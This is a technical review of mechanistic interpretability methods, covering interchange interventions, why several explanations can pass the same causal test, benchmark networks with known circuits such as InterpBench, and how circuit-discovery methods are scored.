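### Inputs the tester did not sample

Testing every pair is possible for XOR but not for a language model, so researchers usually sample pairs at random. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the measured IIA as an estimate and uses a standard bound to calculate its margin of error. About 740 random pairs are enough to estimate IIA to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to within one. These figures assume that the tester fixed the number of pairs in advance. A tester who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs wider intervals, which Asiaee also provides.

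A larger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. Suppose the XOR tester had only swapped values between inputs with the same *b*. When *b* is 0, *a* OR *b* and *a* AND NOT *b* both equal *a*, and when *b* is 1, neither depends on *a*. The wrong algorithm would have passed all eight of these swaps, though it passes only two of the eight between inputs with different values of *b*. The choice of interventions also matters. In Asiaee's example, swapping each of an algorithm's variables with probability 0.1 tests a weaker claim than swapping them with probability 0.5 each.

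Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use such patterns to diagnose a faulty hypothesis. They trained GPT-2-small, an early language model, to compute (*o₁* AND *o₂*) OR *o₃*. The hypothesis that one site in a middle layer held the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The researchers recorded which pairs of inputs allowed successful swaps of the site's values in both directions, then looked for groups in which almost every pair did. The inputs split according to whether *o₁* AND *o₂* was true. Swaps usually worked within each group but often failed between groups.

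When *o₁* AND *o₂* is false, the final answer equals *o₃*, so a site that tracked only *o₃* would appear correct within that group. Such a site would score 0.81 on random pairs, close to the measured 0.78. Li and colleagues used the split to revise the algorithm, adding *o₁* AND *o₂* as a separate variable. The search then found a site for that variable with a nearly perfect score.

### Variables the tester did not try

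When Geiger and colleagues test one variable, they fold the algorithm's other intermediate steps into the calculation of the output. A perfect score for *u* therefore supports the claim that the XOR network computes *a* OR *b* and then somehow combines the result with the inputs, but it does not show that the network computes *v*. To establish the whole algorithm, the tester also has to swap *v* alone, and to swap *u* and *v* together, taking their values from different sources.

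A site that passes may also contain something more detailed than the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ by one word, as in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". The proposed algorithm first works out whether one word implies the other, then reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. This algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00.

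Geiger and colleagues then searched within the coordinates assigned to the relation between the words and found a smaller part that carried the identity of one word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The coordinates apparently stored both words rather than the relation between them. They had passed the earlier test because copying two words from one run to another also copies their relation. The same check on the network that compared pairs of objects gave an IIA of about 0.5, which suggests that this network did store the result of the comparison.

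### Activity the algorithm does not mention

An algorithm can pass every swap even if it does not account for neurons that the network needs. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x₁* and *x₂*. One neuron holds *x₁* − *x₂* if that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for *x₂* − *x₁*, and a third holds *x₁* + *x₂*. The output is half the sum of all three.

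We can describe this network with an algorithm that leaves out the third neuron and has the output take *x₁* + *x₂* directly from the inputs. Every swap of the two difference neurons then gives the predicted result, because the third neuron still computes its usual value from the base input. But on the input (5, 3), the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, the output is 5, and switching off the third neuron reduces it to 1. A tester would discover this only by intervening on the third neuron, which the algorithm leaves out.

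IIA also doesn't measure changes in the network's activity that leave its final answer the same. A classifier's final answer is usually the most probable class, so a swap that cuts the network's confidence in that class from 99% to 51% still counts as a complete success.

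## Why several explanations can pass the same causal test

A perfect IIA means that a network behaves as one algorithm predicts, but a different algorithm might score just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, meaning that only one explanation of a behaviour can meet researchers' standards. They chose networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

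### Exhaustive searches of tiny networks

Their first example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it using the two approaches that researchers usually take with larger models.

One approach is to find the relevant parts first and interpret them afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates by choosing a threshold for each neuron above which its activity counts as 1. Different thresholds can give different gates. For example, suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both its inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. A threshold of 0.25 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold of 0.75 makes it an AND gate. The circuits had an average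 of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

The other approach is to start with an algorithm and search the network for its steps, as is done with interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and tried every way of assigning their steps to groups of neurons. After they removed redundant versions, 159 of these mappings had an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

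They repeated the searches on many networks of different sizes, leaving out those in which they found no valid explanation:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of perfect mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low, because in these runs the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

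Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They could not search all of it, so they searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They take this as a sign that the problem does not disappear in larger networks, but the evidence is weak because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks.

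### Which of these explanations are rivals?

Explanations at different levels in Marr's scheme can all be true of the same network. To avoid counting these as conflicts, Méloux and colleagues compare only explanations of the same behaviour that simplify the network in the same way. By their definition, two such explanations are incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

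Even so, the totals overstate the disagreement. If a connection that has no effect is added to a working circuit, the result counts as a second working circuit, even though it contains the first. The readings only have to fit a circuit's activity on ordinary inputs, whereas the 159 mappings also had to pass intervention tests.

Some of the algorithms that pass interventions are also the same method in different words. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 4 formulas that passed, out of the 56 they tried. The first is *either but not both*. The second swaps the labels 0 and 1 at both intermediate steps, so it places the same information in the same neurons. The other two add a step that never changes the answer. None of the four is *one without the other*. The more serious ambiguity in this network is about location, because the OR could be in either of two neurons.

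*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and an algorithm may agree exactly under matching interventions, but that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. If the network has spare copies of a variable, an explanation that names only one of them is incomplete rather than false.

Researchers sometimes propose conflicting algorithms for the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams whose explanations of a model both appeared valid, although the proposed mechanisms contradicted each other. Their *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats faithfulness as a matter of Marr's algorithmic level, so an explanation has to match the network's intermediate states as well as its outputs. This standard rules out many explanations,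 but applying it requires choosing an alignment map to compare an algorithm's states with a network's.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that if there are no limits on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
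- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The XOR network with one neuron for OR and another for AND fails the second condition. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both turn neuron 1 on and leave neuron 2 off, so no map could recover "*a* without *b*" from its activity. But suppose that neuron 1 has the value 1 on (1, 0) and 0.99 on (0, 1). The network still works by combining an OR and an AND, but its activity now reveals exactly which input it received. A tester could then make it appear to compute *p* = *a* AND NOT *b*, the first step of *one without the other*:

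1. Translate the activity of the two neurons into two new coordinates, one for the value of *p* and one that identifies the input.
2. To swap *p*, take the first coordinate from the source and keep the second from the base. With base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), this gives "*p* = 1, input (1, 1)", a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run.
3. The algorithm predicts an output of 1 for this combination. Since no ordinary input produces it, the tester can translate it back into any unused activity that makes the network output 1, such as 0.98 in neuron 1 and 0 in neuron 2.

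Only four such combinations can arise in the 16 swaps, so the tester can arrange for the wrong algorithm to pass all 16, whereas it passed 10 when the tester swapped single neurons. The general proof constructs a map of this kind one layer at a time. At each layer, the algorithm's values remain recoverable and the network still gives the algorithm's answer, but the map itself ends up performing the algorithm's computation.

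The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps built from neural networks that can run in reverse, first on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Rotations had worked poorly in the third layer, but the more flexible maps reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer for the algorithms that store the result of a comparison. IIA still exceeded 80% in networks with random weights. For an algorithm that stores the first object's identity, it stayed near 50%, perhaps because the maps were still too small.

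The second task was to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the names appear in the same order both times, then uses this to choose a name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million, learned the task, but the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size.

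The theorem does not cover these untrained models, since they cannot do the task. That makes the result stronger evidence against the causal test, because a model that cannot complete the sentences can hardly be running an algorithm for completing them. The maps must have learned the task themselves, though not in general, since IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences.

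### What a known algorithm can still settle

Suppose an engineer builds the leaky XOR network and a method reports that the network uses *one without the other*. The engineer knows this is wrong only because they know how the network was made. Rerunning the test would not reveal the mistake, because both algorithms score 16 out of 16 if the method may use any map.

Testing an explanation method on a model with a known algorithm can expose weaknesses in the causal test as well as in the method. If the method finds the planted algorithm, we still need to know whether it would also have accepted a different one. If it finds something else, the result may be wrong, the same algorithm with different labels, or a correct description of a redundant copy in the model. A benchmark needs rules for these cases before scoring begins.

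Researchers who study ordinary models have no such record of construction, so they have to rely on assumptions. *Position* (2026) argues that they should state these assumptions, and lists common ones for each method. For example, researchers who swap activity between runs may assume that their circuit includes every causal pathway and that the swap does not activate a normally dormant pathway. Once an assumption is stated, other researchers can test whether it holds.

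### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, and their results partly support this. As the Pythia model with 410 million weights learned the name task, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. But the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task.

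Simple maps do not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings in one XOR network, all of which assigned each step directly to neurons, without any rotation. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the proposed variable. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

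Restricting the map can also hide a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information in non-linear ways, which a linear map could miss. *Parasite Features* describes a similar trade-off, in which rotations fail on tasks that need more flexible maps, but those maps are more likely to find spurious pathways. Testing on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names, seems a better safeguard than limiting the map alone, because it directly checks whether the map has memorised its training examples.

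*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead assumes that many of the low-level variables in the system being explained do similar jobs. Under this assumption, an existing method for learning causal graphs can recover a causal abstraction without anyone proposing an algorithm first. The paper confirms this in simulations with a known answer. For a network trained on arithmetic, the results could only be assessed qualitatively, so whether ordinary networks satisfy the assumption remains open.

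### Comparing with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases in which heat-maps, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

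Their own experiments use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activity. From the activity of an untrained BERT model, a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. To measure what training adds, Méloux and colleagues compared probes on the trained model with probes on 20 randomised copies, using the formula

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

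With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network beats every copy. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but no layer passed this test. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

The test measures whether training made the property easier to read, so a failure here does not mean that the trained model lacks information about sentiment. Even a random network reacts differently to different words, so a probe can learn which reactions go with good reviews.

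The same comparison would have exposed the name-completion result as an artefact, because the algorithm fitted untrained models perfectly. But the comparison cannot distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network but not random ones. Méloux and colleagues themselves call removing such artefacts a "very low bar".

### Preferring simpler explanations

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by considering their other merits. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compile a list of such merits, which they call explanatory virtues, from the philosophy of science. A good explanation should be accurate and simple, account for several phenomena at once, and make successful predictions about new cases. It should also be hard to vary, which they define as a local maximum of

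log(accuracy) − complexity

In other words, no small change to the explanation would improve its fit by more than it adds in complexity.

It is difficult to decide how to measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss counting the entities in an explanation, measuring the length of its description, and finding the shortest program that could generate it, and they note that these measures may rank explanations differently. This can happen even with two descriptions of XOR. *Either but not both* needs three two-input gates and one NOT, while *one without the other* needs three two-input gates and two NOTs. They tie if we count only two-input gates, but the first is simpler if we count every gate.

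The network also may not use the simpler algorithm. An engineer can build an XOR network that uses *one without the other*, and choosing the explanation with fewer gates would then give the wrong answer. Simplicity is good evidence only if training tends to produce simple algorithms. In the exhaustive searches, Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account.

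Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that how best to measure simplicity is an open question. The method they find most promising, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a formal proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. This makes the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity measurable, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

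### Settling for prediction and control

Perhaps an explanation only needs to let people predict and change what a network does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues describe a dispute over distributed alignment search in which critics showed that an intervention can work by activating a dormant pathway, and so misrepresent how the network normally operates. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the network.

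The dead-salmon paper by Méloux and colleagues makes this standard more precise. Researchers first decide which causal questions *q* an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the lowest average error:

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer to *q* according to *e*)

Once researchers have made these choices, the network determines which explanation does best, though several may tie. The standard can be demanding. For example, the maps that matched untrained models on familiar names would fail it if the questions included sentences with new names.

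If two explanations do equally well on every question that matters to someone, that person loses nothing by using either. But the two may still disagree on questions nobody thought to include. This matters because people often want to know a network's algorithm so that they can predict its behaviour in unforeseen cases.

### Asking whether two networks work alike

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) pursue the more modest goal of determining whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

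To test this, they create variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour. They then check whether a variant's internal activity is closer to that of its parent or to that of the other network, judging closeness by how well a linear function can turn one network's activity into the other's. If *r* is the share of comparisons in which the parent is closer, the score, called congruity, is

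congruity = 1 − |2*r* − 1|

If the networks work alike, the parent should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the parent is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count duplicates. They converted each program into a network and made 100 variants of it, all with the same underlying algorithm and at least 96% accuracy. Networks built from the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how similar the methods were.

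Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. These results agree with the earlier studies but are not fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter. If several circuits are valid, using a different one might change the score.

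Their theory also implies that similar activity in two networks does not always establish that the networks' algorithms are similar. They prove that the distance between two algorithms is at most the sum of the difference in the networks' activity, error terms, and a term for each algorithm that measures how much its implementations can vary. A very abstract algorithm, such as "compute the right answer somehow", allows almost any implementation, so its term is large and the upper bound is too loose to be informative.

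An engineer could still use the method to test whether an ordinary trained network works the same way as one built to run a known algorithm. Low congruity would be harder to interpret, because the trained network might run the same algorithm but represent its variables in a way that no linear function can translate.

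## Networks built to run a known algorithm and the scores for finding it

To test explanation methods, researchers have built dozens of networks that run known algorithms. Nearly all are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer turns each symbol or word fragment of its input, called a token, into a list of numbers, and its components read these lists and add to them. An attention head moves information between positions in the input, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position on its own. Each component can read the output of any earlier one, so we can draw the network as a graph with an edge from every component to every later one. A circuit is a subset of these edges.

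### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr, a tool from 2023, produces transformers without any training. Someone writes an algorithm in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, and Tracr calculates weights that carry it out. One such program, frac_prevs, reports at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter *x*. It has two steps:

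1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an *x* and 0 otherwise. This needs no information from other positions, so an MLP block can do it.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point. This combines positions, so it takes an attention head, which gives equal weight to the current position and every earlier one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x | x |
| Output of the MLP block | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
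| Output of the attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

In each layer of a transformer, the attention heads come before the MLP block. A network that needs an MLP block followed by a head must therefore have two layers, with the first layer's heads and the second layer's MLP block unused.

The algorithm in a compiled network is known exactly, but compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero. A method could therefore do well on a compiled network just by looking for nonzero weights. Compiled networks also store each feature separately, whereas trained networks are thought to pack many features into the same neurons. Tracr's developers tried compressing the networks' activity to make them more realistic, but components that were entirely zero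 stayed zero.

### Training a network to follow a program

Another approach is to train an ordinary network to follow the compiled one. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses interchange interventions for this purpose. Let *H* be the compiled network and *L* the one in training. The trainer first assigns each component *V* of the circuit in *H* to a component Π(*V*) in the same layer of *L*, then repeats these steps:

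1. Draw a base input *b*, a source input *s* and a component *V*.
2. Run *H* on *b* with *V* taking its value from *s*, and record the output.
3. Run *L* on *b* with Π(*V*) taking its value from *s*.
4. Adjust the weights of *L* to bring its output closer to that of *H*.

The quantity that training reduces is

IIT loss = Σ Loss(*H*(*b*, with *V* from *s*), *L*(*b*, with Π(*V*) from *s*))

This procedure never intervenes on components of *L* outside the circuit, so they may still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 using only one of its three nodes. Suppose the nodes hold 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*, and the output is their sum. Swapping the first node always gives the right result because the other two cancel. But if the base input is 4 and the source input is 10, swapping only the second node changes the output from 14 to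 20.

Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty for such effects and call the result strict interchange intervention training. If *W* is a component outside the circuit and *y* is the correct output for the base, the added term is

Strictness loss = Σ Loss(*y*, *L*(*b*, with *W* from *s*))

A third term, Loss(*y*, *L*(*b*)), keeps the network accurate when nobody intervenes. For the main 16 networks, training continued until every swap inside the circuit had the predicted effect on a separate set of inputs and no swap outside it changed the output.

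Swapping one outside component at a time does not reveal redundant copies. For later networks, Gupta and colleagues chose each outside component with probability one half and swapped all the chosen ones together.

The InterpBench benchmark has 86 networks. 85 of them implement RASP programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or spotting spam keywords, and the other implements a simplified circuit for the name-completion task.

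### How exact the answer key is

Strict training mostly confined the computation to the intended circuit. In 14 of the 16 main networks, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 1% of the time. The maximum was 4% in one of the other two networks and 9% in the other, frac_prevs. Without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often had large effects.

Results were less clear under other interventions, such as setting a component to zero. This is harsher than swapping the component's value, because it may never be zero in ordinary use. In a network that compares the frequencies of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. A component outside the circuit can add a constant that later components rely on, and swapping would not reveal this. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers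 consider zeroing unreliable, but they concede that the circuits may not be entirely true.

Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the outside components at once with their average values. Accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The frac_prevs network, whose correct answers lie between 0 and 1, was almost never within 0.05 of the correct fraction and was within 0.25 only 84% of the time. They suggest that changing so many components together puts the network in states it never encountered in training. Given these results, the answer key for these 16 networks is reliable mainly for the interventions used in training, which swapped one outside component at a time.

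Circuits that researchers have found by hand are much less certain. Gupta and colleagues repeated the swaps in GPT-2-small, using a widely cited circuit for name completion. Swapping a component inside the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, but some outside components had more effect than some inside ones. Swapping the first MLP block, which the original study had not examined, changed the output 99.9% of the time.

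### How natural the networks are

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the trained networks resemble ordinary ones. For frac_prevs, they compared the networks' weight distributions using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one.

Gupta and colleagues also applied a circuit discovery method to each kind of network and recorded how accuracy changed as the method discarded more components. The correlation between these changes and those in ordinary networks was 0.80 for strictly trained networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. Networks trained without the strictness loss were slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support any claim. Neither check is very demanding, since two networks can have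 the same distribution of weights and still organise their computation differently.

Each InterpBench network has a single circuit, whereas components in ordinary networks often serve several purposes. In a forum post, *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Anders and Garriga-Alonso pursue a variant in which several known circuits share components. Gupta and colleagues adopted a suggestion from the post to add the three losses together and update the weights once per step, which made training more stable. They leave networks with many circuits to future work.

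### Adding more tasks

Building these networks does not yet seem routine. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs, but only 8 of the resulting networks were usable. Another 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. Gupta and colleagues had set the weight of the strictness loss separately for each task, from 0.4 to 10, and found that results on some tasks varied considerably with the random starting point.

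InterpBench also has less variety than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues considered 84 of its networks and dropped 48 because they had the same circuits as 8 others. Many of the programs process each token separately, for example by doubling a number, taking its sine or testing whether it is prime. A single MLP block can compute any of these, so a method that finds the circuit for one will probably find it for the rest.

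### Ranking edges against a known circuit

Most discovery methods give every edge a score, and users choose how many of the highest-scoring edges to keep. AUROC evaluates the whole ranking, so it does not depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it.

For example, suppose we reduce the frac_prevs network to its tokens, MLP block, attention head and output, and ignore the signal that tells the head where each token is. There are six possible edges, three of which form the circuit. A method might score them as follows:

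| Edge | Score | In the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Head → output | 0.9 | Yes |
| Tokens → MLP block | 0.8 | Yes |
| Tokens → head | 0.5 | No |
| MLP block → head | 0.4 | Yes |
| MLP block → output | 0.2 | No |
| Tokens → output | 0.1 | No |

Pairing each edge in the circuit with each edge outside it gives nine pairs. The circuit's edge has the higher score in eight of them, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In the ninth pair, the circuit's edge from the MLP block to the head scores lower than the outside edge from the tokens to the head.

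A high AUROC can be misleading when the circuit is small. Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 edges belong to the circuit, and a method ranks 30 wrong edges above all 20. Each correct edge still outranks 950 of the 980 wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.97, but a user who kept the top 20 edges would have none of the circuit.

### Faithfulness scores for ordinary networks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for ordinary language models, had no list of correct edges. They instead measured how much of a network's behaviour a circuit preserves when the rest of the network takes its values from an altered input. Let *m* be the network's preference for the original input's correct answer over the altered input's correct answer. If *N* is the full network, *C* the circuit and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every component takes its value from the altered input, then faithfulness is

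*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

For example, suppose the right name to complete a sentence is "Mary", and the altered sentence makes it "John". The network's preference for "Mary" is 4. It falls to −4 when all components take altered values, and to 2 when only the circuit keeps its original values. Then *f* = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that lower the preference for the right answer.

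To avoid depending on one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If *k* is the share of edges kept, they calculate two areas:

- CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ *f*(*Cₖ*) d*k*, where higher is better
- CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − *f*(*Cₖ*)| d*k*, where 0 is best

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have *f* = 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 1 over the other half, while another's have 0.8 and 1. The first method has the better CPR (1.2 against 0.9), but the second has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.2). CPR is suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the network does on that task, including its mistakes.

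Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Half of each area comes from circuits with more than half the edges, and only 5% comes from circuits with under 5% of the edges. Those small circuits are the ones people could hope to understand. Random rankings had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. A method would get about 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half the network.

### How discovery methods rank

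The main methods differ in whether they carry out interventions or estimate their effects:

| Method | How it selects edges |
|---|---|
| Edge activation patching | Swaps the value on each edge separately and measures the effect |
| ACDC | Works backwards from the output and removes edges whose removal changes little |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the swaps at once |
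| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | Averages gradients over several steps between the original and altered cases |
| Learned masks, such as subnetwork probing and UGS | Train a mask that preserves the output while keeping few edges or components |
| Information flow routes | Keep an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input |

On the main 16 InterpBench networks, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC had significantly higher AUROC than EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. In an earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, ACDC and subnetwork probing had performed about equally well. ACDC's advantage over the edge version of subnetwork probing was statistically significant but very small, and it would not remain significant after correction for the ten comparisons they made. They could not distinguish ACDC from EAP-IG.

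Mueller and colleagues tested methods on four language models, from GPT-2-small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. The tasks were name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. A version of EAP-IG did best on average by both CPR and CMD. Methods that selected whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size.

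The workshop BlackboxNLP then invited other researchers to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for name completion in GPT-2-small, compared with 1.85 for the best version of EAP-IG and 2.30 for edge activation patching. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This method's CMD was often as good as or better than that of the existing methods, but on one set of multiple-choice questions it was 0.45 with Llama-3.1, compared with 0.09 for EAP. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its method did well with GPT-2-small but badly with Qwen-2.5, where its CMD for name completion was 0.57.

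Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won, because the best one depends on the measure. They report no scores for the submitted methods on a network with a known circuit, so these gains show that the circuits preserve behaviour better, but not that they contain more of the right edges.

### Do the two kinds of score agree?

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to follow a known circuit for name completion and measured each method's AUROC on it. The table sets these scores beside CMD for the same task in two ordinary models:

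| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2-small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing values with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, swapping values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

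Information flow routes and one version of EAP-IG have the same AUROC but very different CMD. Edge activation patching has the best CMD for GPT-2-small, but on the known circuit it did worse than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Neither reason explains well why it would do worse than chance.

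The comparison has an obvious weakness, because the two scores come from different networks. Tan and colleagues calculated both kinds for the same 16 networks with known circuits. The table gives the averages, including average precision, which rewards a method for putting correct edges near the top of its ranking:

| Method | AUROC | Average precision | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
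| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| PGExplainer, adapted to transformers | 0.879 | 0.553 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.847 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.819 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

ACDC and EAP-IG do well on every measure, but some other methods rank high on one measure and low on another. EAP comes third by AUROC and last by CMD, while subnetwork probing on edges comes fifth by AUROC and second by CMD. The rank correlation between AUROC and CMD, counting low CMD as good, is 0.43, which is weak evidence of any general relationship because it covers only six methods.

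Some of the disagreement reflects the methods' different objectives. Subnetwork probing learns to preserve the network's output, which is what CMD measures. Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network on 25 networks whose circuits they knew, then used it to predict the circuits of the other 16. Its predictions had an average precision of 0.489, close to that of subnetwork probing on edges, but a CMD of 0.179, worse than every method in the table. Its training rewarded recognising edges that belong to circuits, but not preserving the output.

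A set of edges can also preserve a network's behaviour without being the intended circuit, as the exhaustive searches of XOR networks showed. Conversely, when Gupta and colleagues averaged out everything except the known circuit for frac_prevs, the network failed, so the correct circuit would get a low faithfulness score under that intervention.

AUROC overstates how well all these methods would work in practice. In the median network, the circuit contained only 5.7% of the edges. When Tan and colleagues allowed each method no more edges than the true circuit had, no method recovered more than 59% of the circuit in the median network. The ranking also depended on how they calculated AUROC. ACDC had the highest median when they used every available threshold, but EAP-IG had the highest when they used only ten circuit sizes, as in MIB.

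### Finding a variable instead of a circuit

MIB also tests whether methods can find where a network stores a particular variable. Researchers propose an algorithm and use each method to look for activity that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. For addition, the variable might be the carry from the ones column. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

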